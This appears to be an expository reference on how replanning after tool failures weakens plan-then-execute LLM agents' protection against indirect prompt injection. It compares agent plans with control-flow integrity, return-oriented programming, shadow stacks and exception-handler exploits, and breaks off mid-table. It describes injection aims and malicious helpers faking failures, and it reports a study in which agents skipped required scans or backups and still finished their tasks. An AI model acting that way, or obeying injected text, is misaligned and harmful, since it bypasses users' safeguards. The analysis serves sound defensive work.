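# Replanning after failures as an attack surface for plan-then-execute agents

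## Planning before reading, and replanning after a failure

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that read an inbox, send an email, edit a file or fetch a web page. The model only produces text. When it writes a tool call, with the tool's name and some arguments, the surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to tools, gives the example of a weather tool that takes a city name and returns the temperature and conditions.

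Many results contain text from strangers, since anyone can send an email or publish a web page. Language models cannot reliably tell text they should obey from text they should only process. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, placing instructions in data that an agent will read while it works for its user. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) list unauthorized tool calls, theft of private data, distorted answers and exhausted resources among the possible aims. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defenses rely on the current class of language models, so they look to the design of the system around the model.

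An agent's exposure to hostile text depends greatly on when it decides what to do. In the common ReAct design (short for "reason and act"), the model writes a thought, makes one tool call, reads the result and writes the next thought, so a hostile sentence in any result can sway every later decision. In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner, usually a strong model, first writes the whole list of steps from the user's request, and an executor then carries them out.

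*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a guide for people who build such systems, describes executors that range from a plain loop over tool calls to a full ReAct agent working on one step. Some versions add a verifier, a person or program that checks the plan before anything runs. The guide also gives reasons for the design that are unrelated to attackers: the expensive model runs once or a few times instead of at every step, and writing out a full plan tends to improve the reasoning. However, the agent is slow to start, since the planning call for a complex task can take 3,000 to 4,500 tokens.

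### Plans, policies and the two flows

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) represents a step as *e* = (*a*, *I*, *O*), where *a* is an action such as "read email", *I* is its inputs and *O* is its outputs. A plan is an ordered sequence of steps, *p* = (*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ), or more generally a directed graph of them. A policy π is a separate rule that determines whether a step is allowed given the history so far, with π(*e*) = 1 when it is. A policy therefore permits a subset of all possible plans. One policy might limit the agent to the tools that a task needs, while another might allow money transfers only to verified contacts.

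Beurer-Kellner and colleagues have a two-step example that shows what a fixed plan protects. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe. In the notation above, the plan is:

- *e*₁ = (read calendar; today's date; the schedule)
- *e*₂ = (send email; John's address and the schedule; a sent message)

The control flow is the order of the agent's actions: it reads the calendar, sends one email, and stops. The data flow is the path that values take between steps. Here, the schedule passes from the output of *e*₁ to the input of *e*₂. An attacker who controls one calendar entry can't use it to add a third step, because the plan existed before the agent opened the calendar, and can't redirect the email, because John's address came from the user. The attacker can still use the entry to change the body of the email in any way.

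### Why planning first earns the name of control-flow integrity

Del Rosario and colleagues describe this protection as control-flow integrity, a term from software security for defenses that restrict a program to the jumps in a graph fixed in advance. They argue that an injection does its worst damage by changing what the agent decides to do next. A plan-then-execute agent makes those decisions before it reads any outside data, so its control flow is "locked in", and a hostile tool result can corrupt a value but cannot trigger a new action. They note that the data flow stays exposed, and they recommend checking and filtering whatever passes between steps.

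A plan-then-execute agent's security depends on it making decisions before it reads tool output, and two ordinary engineering choices weaken this protection. The first is using a ReAct agent as the executor, because it makes small decisions within each step after reading what that step returned. The guide's sample code for LangGraph, a software library for building agents, limits the damage by giving the executor one tool per step, so a hijacked step can misuse only that tool.

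The second choice is replanning, which the guide recommends: "A static plan is a brittle plan." After each step, a model in the role of re-planner receives the user's objective, the original plan and the history of every executed step with its outcome. It then continues, writes a new plan or declares the task complete. The outcomes include tool results, which the original planner never saw. The guide presents the loop as a source of resilience and does not revisit the injection argument in light of it. Xiang and colleagues do, and they use the term "security paradox" for the problem that an agent's surroundings can influence its plan if the agent can adapt to them.

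### The billing example

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the need for replanning with a case that involves no attacker. A user asks a data-analysis agent to pull last week's sales from a billing service and plot the trend. The planner writes a step that requests the invoices from the address /v1/invoices. When the executor makes the request, the service returns "HTTP 410 Gone" because its operators have replaced that address with /v2/invoices/search.

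According to *410 Gone* in MDN's reference for web developers, this status code means the resource is probably gone for good and clients should not repeat the request. A useful agent would read the current documentation, switch to the new address and adjust the code that interprets the reply. An agent with a strictly fixed plan, as in the CaMeL defense, can keep repeating the failed call and never draw the chart.

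### What the agent can do next, and what outsiders can reach

An agent usually learns of a failure only through text. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes the typical sequence: the software runs the call, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole history to the model again. The Model Context Protocol recommends that client software pass tool execution errors to the model so that the model can correct itself. The *Errors* page of its developer documentation describes a tool error as something the model "reads and recovers from". The model therefore reads text chosen by whoever writes the error message.

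*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, lists twelve ways an agent can recover from a failure, from waiting out a rate limit to abandoning the whole approach. For security, it is enough to distinguish five courses of action, because they differ in how much they let an outsider decide.

**Retrying** means making the same call again. It suits what Woo and colleagues call transient errors, such as a dropped connection. If a fixed rule controls the retries, outside data affects only whether and how often the call is repeated. That can still do harm, because an operation may have succeeded despite a timeout, and a blind retry may then make the same payment twice. If the model instead retries with a corrected value named in the error, the failure report supplies an argument to the call, which lets an outsider influence the data flow. Models also often fail to retry when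 they should. Woo and colleagues tested six open models of 7 to 35 billion parameters, and five of them repeated the call in at most 37% of cases after a transient error left in the tool message.

**Taking a prepared branch.** The planner can write alternatives in advance, such as "if tool A fails, try tool B", which Del Rosario and colleagues recommend for foreseeable failures. Outside data can then affect which of the planner's paths the agent takes, but cannot add a new one. Xiang and colleagues note that nobody can list every error beforehand, and that an attacker who controls the signal that triggers a branch may be able to choose which one the agent takes. In the billing case, the planner can easily write "if the call fails, look up the documentation", but it does not yet know the new address or reply format, so the useful part of the repair has to come from the page that the agent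 looks up.

**Revising the plan.** In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe how replanning works in systems where a central orchestrator hands subtasks to helper agents. Replanning keeps the completed subtasks and their stored outputs, and replaces the pending ones with a new sequence, which may have a different length and use any agents and capabilities. If the first subtask fails, the whole plan can change. Outside data can enter through the error text, the outputs of earlier steps, and anything the agent reads while working out a repair. In the billing case, that includes at least the 410 response and the documentation page. All of this data affects which steps come next, the choice that planning first was supposed to protect.

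Such an agent's exposure depends partly on how often it replans. Mallick and colleagues consider a system that rewrites its policy from the helpers' outputs each time it needs a new plan, and conclude that it amounts to a ReAct-style agent, with the same weakness to injection. An agent that replans once in a long task exposes far fewer decisions, but that one decision can replace every remaining step.

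**Asking the user.** A person can approve the new plan or supply the missing fact. Outside data can then reach that person, because the description of the problem may draw on the failure report. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool server can also answer a call by requesting input, such as a GitHub username, in its own wording. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Drawing on a user study, Del Rosario and colleagues add that people are good at catching a faulty concrete action but worse at judging a whole plan, because a model's plan can be "convincingly wrong". This is a problem for replanning, where people often have to approve a plan.

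*When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark of recovery from tool failures, includes a prompt that tells the agent to stop when no available tool or approach can complete a required step, and to report which step failed and why. An agent that stops takes no further actions that an outsider could influence, but anyone who can make a step fail can stop the task. In the billing case, the user gets no chart even though the sales figures are available at a new address.

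Agents may also skip the failed step and carry on, which changes the plan without anyone reviewing the change. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the failed step was a protective one, such as scanning a file before uploading it or backing it up before editing it. They ran seven models on twelve task templates and injected faults, but planted no instructions. When the faults targeted the protective services, the agents performed the sensitive action without the required protection in 41 of 249 normally completed runs (16%), compared with 9 of 247 (4%) when the faults were random. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still finished the user's task, so a user looking only at the outcome would have noticed nothing. These agents chose how to recover without an enforced policy, and the rates may not carry over to stricter designs. But the experiment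 shows that an outsider can influence an agent's next steps by making a call fail, without supplying any text for the model to read.

### Threat model

Research on these defenses generally assumes that the user and the planner can be trusted. Xiang and colleagues assume that the system's instructions and the user's request are trustworthy, but that part of the environment is compromised, including some emails, web pages, and tool outputs. This excludes malicious users and hostile text that a user accidentally pastes into the request. Planning first would not help in those cases, because the planner reads the request.

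Trusting the planner means assuming that nobody has tampered with it, but a trusted planner may still be deceived. Mallick and colleagues list the planner among their trusted components and still expect that hostile text in its input could make it serve an attacker, which is why it matters so much what the planner reads.

The studies assume attackers of different strength. Ma and colleagues' attacker can only cause temporary failures in services that matter for security. The usual injection attacker writes text that a tool later returns. Mallick and colleagues assume the strongest attacker, a malicious helper agent that fully controls what it sends back to the orchestrator and when. This helper can report a failure that never happened, and so choose when the planner replans. It may aim to gain a capability that the policy forbids, send data to an agent that should not have it, trap the system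 in endless replanning, or add and remove steps while staying within every rule.

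## Return-oriented programming and the limits of control-flow integrity

Del Rosario and colleagues borrowed the term control-flow integrity (CFI) from research on memory corruption in C and C++ programs, which attackers have long exploited to take over browsers, servers and document readers. CFI, which dates from 2005, restricts a program to a fixed graph of permitted steps, and researchers have since worked out in some detail which attacks this stops and which it lets through.

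### From a memory error to borrowed code

A running program keeps its instructions and its data in the same memory. Programmers divide the instructions into functions. When one function calls another, the processor saves the location where the first should resume, called the return address. It saves this address on the stack, a region of memory that also holds the called function's working data. When the called function finishes, the processor reads the return address and continues from there.

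C does not check that data fits the space set aside for it. If a function reserves room for 64 characters and copies in a longer message, the extra characters overwrite whatever lies beyond, which may include the return address. Whoever wrote the message can then choose what code the processor runs when the function returns. This is a buffer overflow, the classic memory error. Other memory errors let an attacker corrupt a function pointer, a stored address the program uses to call a function.

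*The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) splits such an attack into two tasks. The attacker must divert the program from its normal course and then make it do what the attacker wants. Early attackers handled the second task by putting machine code in the message and pointing the return address at that code. Defenders responded with W⊕X, a rule that no part of memory may be both writable and executable. The message lands in writable memory, so the processor won't execute the code in it. AMD and Intel added hardware support for the rule, and Windows enforces it as data execution prevention.

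The rule doesn't stop an attacker from diverting the processor to code that the program already contains. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, which has functions for requesting services from the operating system. Defenders thought attacks that reused these functions were tolerable, because the attacker could call one function after another but could not add conditions or loops, and the library's maintainers could always remove the most dangerous functions.

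Shacham showed that neither limit held. The new attack chained together fragments of two or three instructions, each ending in a return instruction that passes control to the next fragment. Together, the fragments could do arithmetic, read and write memory, and branch, so they could carry out any computation without adding new instructions or calling any function. Shacham named the technique return-oriented programming (ROP).

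Removing functions from the library does not help, because many of the fragments are unintended. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, and the processor can start reading at any byte, so the same bytes can be read as different instructions. Shacham compares this to English printed without spaces or punctuation, where the letters of "the address" also contain "head" and "dress". A search of one version of the C library found thousands of usable sequences. *Return-Oriented Programming*, the full paper that later replaced Shacham's, extended the result to SPARC, a very different processor design, so the attack does not depend on the quirks of x86.

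After this, keeping foreign code out no longer seemed enough, because an attacker who controls the order in which a program's own instructions run doesn't need foreign code.

### The graph, the check and the shadow stack

In *Control-Flow Integrity*, Abadi, Budiu and colleagues (2005) tried to prevent the diversion instead. Their tool works out a program's control-flow graph before the program runs. Each node is a stretch of instructions that runs straight through, and an edge connects two nodes if the program may pass from one to the other. The running program may move only along these edges.

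Most jumps need no check, because their destination is part of the code, which the attacker cannot modify. The dangerous ones are computed jumps, such as function returns and calls through function pointers, where the program looks up the destination as it runs. The tool places a label, a bit pattern that occurs nowhere else in the code, at every legitimate destination of such a jump. Just before the jump, it inserts a CFI check that compares the label at the destination with the one the graph requires. If they differ, the program aborts.

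Abadi and colleagues illustrate this with a function, sort2, that sorts two lists. It calls a general sort function twice, first with a "less than" comparison, lt, and then with a "greater than" comparison, gt. Three labels cover the computed jumps:

- Inside sort, the call to the comparison function goes through a pointer. The check there requires label 17, which only lt and gt carry.
- Both comparison functions must return to label 23, the point in sort just after that call.
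- When sort finishes, it must return to label 55, which marks two places in sort2, one after each call.

An attacker who overwrites the pointer can make sort use the wrong comparison and put a list in the wrong order, but can't make that call run anything else.

The threat model allows the attacker to change anything in the program's data memory at any time. The defense assumes that the labels are unique, that the program cannot modify its own code, and that it cannot execute data. Under these assumptions, Abadi and colleagues proved for a simplified machine that execution never leaves the graph. They acknowledge that the assumptions are awkward for programs that generate code as they run. On Windows, the checks made a set of standard benchmark programs 16% slower on average and 45% slower at worst, and they stopped every exploit in a suite of 18 buffer-overflow tests.

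Label 55 has a weakness, however, because the graph does not record which of the two calls to sort is in progress. An attacker can therefore make the second call return to the place after the first. If a program calls a function from thousands of places, the function could return to the place after any of those calls.

A shadow stack removes this freedom. The program keeps a second copy of every return address in protected memory, and each return must go to the address in that copy. A function can then return only to its most recent caller, although many implementations loosen this rule to support exception handling. CFI with a shadow stack slowed the same benchmarks by 21% on average.

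Abadi and colleagues said that CFI does not prevent attacks that stay inside the graph. They gave the example of Nimda, a worm that exploited faulty handling of input strings to make a program launch a command shell. Most of the other exploits they examined had to leave the graph at some point, so CFI would have stopped them.

### Why practical versions allowed too much

Few people could use CFI in this form, for reasons described in *Out Of Control* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014). Many CFI tools need source code or debugging information to work out the graph, and commercial software usually comes without either. A tool that has to guess will miss some legitimate edges. For users, a missing edge is worse than a surplus one, because it makes the check fail on a normal call and stops the program. CFI could also be slow, with reported slowdowns as high as 25% to 50%.

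Having the source code does not fully solve the problem either. *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), a survey of the CFI schemes in real use, points out that the analysis needed for an exact graph is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can work out every pointer's possible targets for every program.

Designers therefore merged labels. A system with only a few labels runs faster and seldom breaks a program by accident. The bin-CFI system used two labels, one for returns and jumps and one for function calls. CCFIR used three, with a separate label for returns into a set of sensitive functions. In the sorting example, two labels would let sort return to the instruction after any call in the program and let the comparison pointer call any function whose address the program uses. Abadi and colleagues had themselves suggested one or two labels as a compromise that would often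 be satisfactory.

Policies of this kind are coarse-grained, though Conti, Crane and colleagues complained in *Losing Control* (2015) that the literature had no clear definition of the term. Becker and colleagues use an easily applied definition based on grouping jump targets into equivalence classes, so that a jump that may reach one member of a class may reach all of them. A coarse-grained policy has the same number of classes for every program, usually a small number. In a fine-grained policy, the number depends on the program, so each computed jump can have its own set of targets.

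Coarse-grained CFI still ruled out more than 98% of the bytes to which an attacker could otherwise have redirected execution. Its designers argued that the remaining targets were too few for ROP. Two research groups tested that claim in 2014, and both found it false.

Göktaş and colleagues modelled the rules of CCFIR, the strictest of the three systems they studied, and looked for code fragments that begin at places those rules permit. Such fragments are longer than the ones in ordinary ROP and have more side effects, so they are harder to combine. The group still found enough of them to adapt a prize-winning exploit from a 2012 hacking contest into a working attack on Internet Explorer 8 under Windows 7. The attack ran the attacker's code while obeying CCFIR's rules and with the usual Windows protections switched on. They also found plenty of suitable fragments in Acrobat Reader, Microsoft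 Office 2013 and Firefox.

In *Stitching the Gadgets*, Davi, Lehmann and colleagues (2014) combined the strictest rule from each of five defenses, including bin-CFI and Microsoft's EMET toolkit, into a policy stricter than any single product. The policy raised an alarm when a program ran too many short code fragments in a row, a sign of ROP. To favor the defenders further, they limited the attacker to a single 848-kilobyte library that nearly every major Windows program loads.

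That library alone contained a Turing-complete set of fragments, meaning one that can express any computation. Davi and colleagues also reworked existing exploits for Adobe Reader and the media player mPlayer to pass the combined checks. Making the alarm more sensitive was hardly realistic, since one of the five defenses had already raised 975 false alarms when its designers tried a different threshold and checked every function call.

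### What a 99% reduction leaves

It's worth asking how these defenses had looked so strong on paper. The usual measure was average indirect target reduction (AIR), the average share of possible destinations that a policy removes from each computed jump. If a program has *n* computed jumps and *S* possible destinations, and the policy lets jump *i* reach a set of destinations *T*ᵢ, then

AIR = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1 − |*T*ᵢ| / *S*).

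*Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi et al., 2015) gives the example of a program with 10 MB of executable code and a policy that achieves an AIR of 99%. An x86 processor can start executing at any byte, so there are about 10 million possible destinations, and the policy still allows 100,000 of them. A ROP attack needs only a handful of useful fragments, and 100,000 destinations are usually far more than enough to find them. The attacker benefits from the absolute number of allowed destinations, which grows with the size of the program even when the percentage stays the same.

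The average can also hide one very weak jump. If a policy restricts 99 of a program's 100 computed jumps to a single destination each but leaves the last one unrestricted, the AIR is still about 99%, yet the attacker can use that last jump to go anywhere. And the measure counts all destinations equally, whether they lead to a harmless calculation or to a function that starts other programs.

Carlini and colleagues tested the point on a tiny program with a realistic flaw. A coarse-grained policy cut the program's possible destinations from 1,850,580 to 19,611, an AIR of 99.06%. Five of the remaining fragments were still enough to achieve every goal they had set the attacker, including running arbitrary code. They propose using such a minimal program as a basic test for any new scheme. Passing the test proves little, but a scheme that fails it will not protect a larger program such as a browser.

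Researchers have since proposed several other measures, but Becker and colleagues find that most of them also count targets without judging their quality. They consider how to measure CFI's effectiveness an open problem.

### Bending the control flow of a perfect graph

These problems could have come from imprecise graphs, so Carlini and colleagues asked what an attacker could do against the best possible graph. They define fully precise static CFI as a policy that permits a jump along an edge if and only if some benign run of the program uses that edge. Removing any edge would break something the program is supposed to do. Nobody knows how to build such a policy, but attacks that succeed even against it reveal limits of the approach itself.

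Suppose an attacker in the sorting example redirects the comparison pointer into the middle of an unrelated function. No benign run makes that jump, so this is control-flow hijacking, and a precise control-flow integrity policy blocks it.

Now suppose the attacker replaces lt with gt during the first sort. The check passes because benign runs do jump from sort to gt, during the second sort. But no benign run uses gt in the first sort, so the program would never produce this sequence. Carlini and colleagues call this control-flow bending, where every step is legal although the complete path may not be. Another case is making the second call to sort return to the place after the first, which a shadow stack would catch. An attacker can also bend control flow without corrupting an address. For example, they might change a flag that records whether the user is an administrator, halfway through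 a request, to steer the program's later decisions.

In a data-only attack, even the complete path is one that a benign run could follow. An attacker who alters the numbers in the list, or the name of a file the program is about to save, changes the result without causing any suspicious step. The altered email body in the schedule example was a data-only attack. No CFI policy, however precise, can detect such attacks, because it checks only the path.

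Carlini and colleagues then examined six real programs. They first asked whether a known flaw in each program still let an attacker control its memory under fully precise CFI. They then assumed the attacker had this control at one moment and asked what the attacker could do with it. Since nobody can build fully precise CFI, they checked by hand that every jump in their attacks also occurs in normal use.

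| Program | Did the known flaw give control of memory? | Arbitrary code without a shadow stack | Arbitrary code with a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx (web server) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache (web server) | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient (file-sharing client) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark (network analyzer) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf (PDF viewer) | Could not reproduce the exploit | Yes | No |
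| MySQL client (database) | Could not reproduce the exploit | Yes | No |

They conclude that powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs. The exception is Apache, where CFI made the flaw useless before the attacker gained any control. The count slightly favors the attacker, because they showed that a flaw can give control of memory in nginx, smbclient and Wireshark but only assumed it for Xpdf and MySQL.

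Adding a shadow stack prevented arbitrary code execution in three of the six programs (nginx, Xpdf and MySQL). The attacker could still read memory in all three, but this is a large improvement, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that CFI without protection for returns "is not secure".

The programs differ because of what each one is built to do. In nginx, only the master process starts other programs, and the graph has no path to that code from the code that handles requests. An attacker therefore cannot reach it when a shadow stack is in place. By contrast, smbclient contains an interpreter that carries out a user's commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can do anything on that server that the user could. CFI adds essentially no protection there, because the dangerous actions are part of the program's normal work.

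Wireshark can save network recordings to disk, and an attacker can use that feature to overwrite any file that the user may write to. The attacker can do the same damage with either a data-only attack, which waits until the user clicks "save" and then swaps the file name, or control-flow bending, which triggers the save function directly through an edge that the control-flow graph permits.

### What CFI achieves, and where it runs

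None of these researchers recommend giving up on CFI. According to Carlini and colleagues, CFI with a shadow stack forces attackers to tailor each exploit to one application, limits them to the operating-system requests the application can make, and sometimes makes a flaw unusable. Göktaş and colleagues also accept that even loose CFI makes attacks harder.

CFI also protects other defenses. If a programmer puts a check before a sensitive operation, such as one that blocks writes to a certain file, an attacker who can jump anywhere in the program can skip the check. Abadi and colleagues showed that CFI prevents this, which makes it a sound base for stricter policies, though it doesn't seem to me to be a complete defense.

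Carlini and colleagues recommend combining CFI with protection for data, so that an attacker cannot corrupt the values that reach powerful functions. They also want researchers to attack new schemes before anyone deploys them.

All the major operating systems now support some form of CFI, but Becker and colleagues found in 2024 that the forms differ widely. Android uses the Clang compiler's fine-grained scheme, in which a function pointer may call only functions of a matching type. Coarse-grained CFI was still common in 2024, ten years after researchers broke it. Windows relies on Control Flow Guard, which is coarse-grained because it puts all permitted call targets into a single class. Microsoft had a fine-grained successor, but only in preview builds. Intel and Arm processors have coarse-grained label checks in hardware, and Intel's also have a hardware shadow stack.

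Coverage was uneven too. Becker and colleagues analyzed more than 77,000 files from 33 Android system images and found CFI in less than 17% of the programs and libraries in recent images. Every program they examined depended on at least one unprotected library, and Clang's scheme lets a checked call jump anywhere inside such a library. On Windows, only 2.63% of files lacked protection. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024), which measured Android and two Linux distributions, reports that adoption is increasing overall, whereas Becker and colleagues saw it stagnate on Android. *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity* (Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers get no direction on how to apply CFI to real software, which may be part of the problem.

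Shadow stacks have gradually moved into hardware. Conti and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a software version, which an attacker could locate in memory. In Intel's design, each call writes the return address to both the regular stack and the shadow stack. Each return compares the two copies, and a mismatch raises a fault (Linux Summit NA, *Intel CET*, 2026). Ordinary instructions cannot write to the shadow stack.

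Linux has been slow to use these features. Its kernel supports shadow stacks for ordinary programs, but the software that loads a program has to switch them on, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control-flow Enforcement Technology (CET) Shadow Stack*. In May 2026, the kernel still did not let ordinary programs use Intel's label checks, according to Patel's *Usermode Indirect Branch Tracking* (2026).

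In July 2026, the Fedora Project's *Enable Shadow Stack by Default on x86_64* proposed turning on shadow stacks by default in Fedora Linux 45, with negligible slowdown. A program would get the protection only if every library it loads at startup supports it, and would otherwise run without it. Firefox and Chrome were not yet compatible, partly because of their just-in-time compilers, which generate machine code while the browser runs.

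## Exception handling in programs compared with replanning in agents

Programs also fail partway through their work, and C++, like many modern languages, has a standard way to recover. A function that cannot continue, perhaps because the computer has run out of memory, throws an exception, an object describing the error. Normal execution stops there, and control passes to a handler, which is code a programmer wrote in advance for errors of that type. The handler may be in the function that failed, in its caller, or many calls further back.

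Attackers found that exception handling in programs bypassed protections that worked well on normal function returns. Replanning plays a similar role in an agent's recovery from failures.

### How a program finds a handler

*Let Me Unwind That For You* (Duta, Freyer and colleagues, 2023) describes how a program searches for an exception handler. A component called the unwinder reads tables that the compiler writes into the program. These tables list the stretches of code that have handlers, the types of error each handler accepts, and where each handler starts. The unwinder also reads the return addresses saved on the stack to find which calls are still in progress.

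*Unwinding The Stack For Fun and Profit*, a talk by the same group, has a small example. One handler covers the code from address 0x1000 to 0x1004 and accepts any error. Another covers 0x2000 to 0x2040 and accepts only "runtime" errors. The program throws a memory-allocation error while three calls are in progress, and the unwinder goes through their return addresses, starting with the most recent:

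1. 0x3042 is outside both ranges, so there is no handler here.
2. 0x2030 is in the second range, but that handler does not accept memory-allocation errors.
3. 0x1002 is in the first range, and that handler accepts anything, so the program continues there.

If no call has a suitable handler, the program usually terminates. On Unix-like systems, the unwinder first searches for a handler without changing the stack. If it finds one, it goes through the calls again, discarding each and running any cleanup code, such as code that frees memory. Before it enters the handler, it also restores values that the discarded functions had saved on the stack.

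The unwinder therefore decides where the program goes next by reading return addresses, and a buffer overflow can overwrite those.

The usual protections for return addresses do not help, because they run their checks when a function returns, and a function that throws an exception skips its return instruction. A shadow stack compares the two copies of the address at the return. A stack canary is a random value that the compiler places between a function's buffers and its return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally changes the canary too, and the function checks the canary just before returning.

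### The Windows handler attacks

Attackers exploited a simpler version of this weakness on Windows two decades ago. 32-bit Windows kept its list of exception handlers on the stack. Each record in the list held the address of a handler and a pointer to the next record. An attacker could overflow a buffer to overwrite a record, then trigger an exception before the function returned. Windows would then call the address the attacker had written.

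*Defeating the Stack Based Buffer Overflow Prevention Mechanism of Microsoft Windows 2003* (Litchfield, 2003) presented the technique as a way around the canaries that Microsoft had just introduced. Microsoft had partly anticipated it, and Windows compared each handler's address with a list of registered handlers stored in the program file, a scheme later known as SafeSEH. But Windows still ran supposed handlers that lay outside every loaded program file. Litchfield suspected that a stricter rule would break some Microsoft application that depended on this. Even a complete list would not have been enough, because an attacker could misuse one of the registered handlers to run their own code.

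Litchfield also criticized how Windows responded to a damaged canary. Before ending the program, it ran a good deal of code, including the code behind the "report this fault to Microsoft" window, in memory the attacker might already have corrupted. Litchfield recommended that the operating system end the program at once.

By 2009, about 20% of the exploits in Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools, overwrote handler records, according to Microsoft's *Preventing the Exploitation of Structured Exception Handler (SEH) Overwrites with SEHOP* (2009). SafeSEH had not solved the problem, partly because developers had to rebuild each program to add the list of handlers.

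SEHOP, Microsoft's second defense, works without rebuilding programs. Windows places a marker record at the end of the list when a thread starts. When an exception occurs, Windows follows the pointers through the list and calls a handler only if it can reach the marker. An overflow usually overwrites a record's pointer before reaching the handler's address, so the chain breaks and Windows ends the program. Microsoft turned SEHOP on by default in Windows Server 2008 but left it off in Windows Vista SP1 because it did not yet know which applications would stop working.

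### Loosening the shadow stack

Exceptions also cause trouble for shadow stacks. An exception can discard several calls at once, leaving them listed on the shadow stack. *Shining Light On Shadow Stacks* (2018), a survey of designs, explains that compact shadow stacks need extra code to discard the same entries, or a later, legitimate return will set off a false alarm. The operating system must therefore be able to move the shadow stack's pointer. Windows Internals' *R.I.P ROP* points out that it must also validate each move, or attackers could move the pointer the same way.

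On Windows, the address of a handler is never on the shadow stack, because no call put it there. Microsoft's */guard:ehcont (Enable EH Continuation Metadata)* describes the workaround, a compiler option that adds a table of every place where the program is allowed to resume after an exception. Windows looks for the requested address on the shadow stack first and then in this table. If a program file has no table, Windows accepts any address inside that file, so that older software keeps working. Developers have to turn the option on.

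The Windows kernel also relaxes the rule for returns. *Analyzing the Windows kernel shadow stack mitigation* (Jullian and Aulnette, 2025) found that when a return address does not match the top of the shadow stack, the kernel searches the rest of it. If the address appears further down, the kernel corrects the shadow stack and lets the program continue. A function can therefore return to any caller still on the stack, not just the most recent one.

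They tested this with their own driver. The system crashed, as it should, when a function returned to an address one byte away from the correct one. It kept running normally when a function skipped its caller and returned to the caller's caller. In a third test, the driver divided by zero inside a block with an exception handler, and the kernel rewrote part of the shadow stack so that execution could resume in the handler.

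### Misleading the unwinder

The Windows attacks needed a writable list of handlers. Most other systems keep this information in read-only memory, so their exception handling looked safer and received less attention. Duta and colleagues showed that an attacker could redirect exception handling on these systems without overwriting the handlers, by changing the return addresses that the unwinder uses to choose among them.

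Duta and colleagues named their attack Catch Handler Oriented Programming (CHOP). It needs a flaw that corrupts the stack and an exception that occurs before the function returns. The unwinder reads the altered return address, misidentifies which part of the program made the call, and enters the handler for that part. The handler is genuine, but it runs in the wrong situation and uses values that the attacker has placed on the stack. Duta and colleagues call the unwinder a confused deputy, meaning a trusted component that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. SafeSEH and SEHOP do not prevent CHOP because they protect the list of handlers, not the search for a handler.

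Duta and colleagues examined 3,303 programs and libraries from the 1,000 most popular packages of Debian, a Linux distribution, to see how common the conditions are. Only 322, about 10%, used exceptions. In half of those, at least 40% of the functions could throw an exception. About 90% of the 322 contained at least one handler that would let an attacker free memory of their choosing, redirect the program, or write a chosen value to a chosen place. The analysis did not determine whether an attacker could satisfy every condition needed to exploit a handler, so 90% is an upper estimate, although a manual check confirmed that most of the reported handlers were usable.

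They also looked through bugs reported by OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service for open-source software. Of 213 bugs that wrote past the end of a buffer on the stack, 80 were in C++ projects that use exceptions.

The group then built working attacks on three known flaws, all of which canaries would otherwise have made unusable:

- PowerDNS Recursor looks up internet addresses. A malicious server's reply overflowed a buffer, and the program threw an exception when it noticed that the data was too long. The length check itself set off the attack, because it ran only after the damage was done.
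- LibRaw reads image files. The vulnerable code could not throw an exception, but the overflow also altered a stored camera model, which sent the program into code that could.
- Apple's smart-card software read an oversized certificate from a card. The exception came later, when the program failed to decompress the certificate.

In each case, the attacker could run commands on the victim's machine. Once the test setup was ready, no exploit took more than two days or 150 lines of code. The group assumed that the attacker had already bypassed address randomization, which hides where code is in memory. They also had to restore the flaw in PowerDNS and add canaries to the program, since the original package had none.

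A test program worked on all seven combinations of operating system and processor tested, including Android and iOS. It also defeated all eight shadow stacks tested: six research designs, the one in Android's compiler, and Intel's hardware version on Windows. A related defense, SafeStack, hindered the attack because it moves return addresses to a separate stack instead of keeping a second copy, but SafeStack does not work with libraries that a program loads as it runs.

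### Extending the checks to the error path

Duta and colleagues propose extending the existing checks to exceptions. The program would check the canary before it throws, and the unwinder would either take return addresses from the shadow stack or check that they match those on the main stack. They expect the canary checks to add little overhead because exceptions should be rare, but using the shadow stack would conflict with the standard that C++ unwinders follow. They also suggest removing handlers that accept any error, to leave an attacker fewer targets.

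Replying to the report on Google's issue tracker, a developer said that LLVM, a major compiler project, should treat the issue as an improvement rather than an urgent flaw, since the technique only helps someone who can already corrupt the program. Intel classed the issue as security-critical.

The two major open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM, both added a check of the stack canary. GCC's *stack-protector* patch checks it before throwing an exception, while LLVM's patch checked it before any call to a function that never returns. A contributor explains in LLVM's *Enhance stack protector* (2023) that such functions include the ones that start the unwinder, and warns that the patch is incomplete by itself. They also include functions that end the program, so the new checks appeared in ordinary C code. Some versions of the Linux kernel stopped booting because the code that sets up the canary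 was now checking it. LLVM's *[StackProtector] don't check stack protector before calling nounwind functions* (2023) narrowed the check to calls to functions that can throw.

More recent designs include the protection from the start. *WATSON* (2026), a shadow stack for embedded devices, covers processor exceptions, which interrupt a program and save its place on the stack.

### What corresponds to what in an agent

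The table sets these mechanisms beside those of a plan-then-execute agent. It is this reference's own comparison, not a published result.

| In a program | In an agent | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph, fixed before the program runs | Plan, written before the agent reads outside data | Well: each limits what can happen next |
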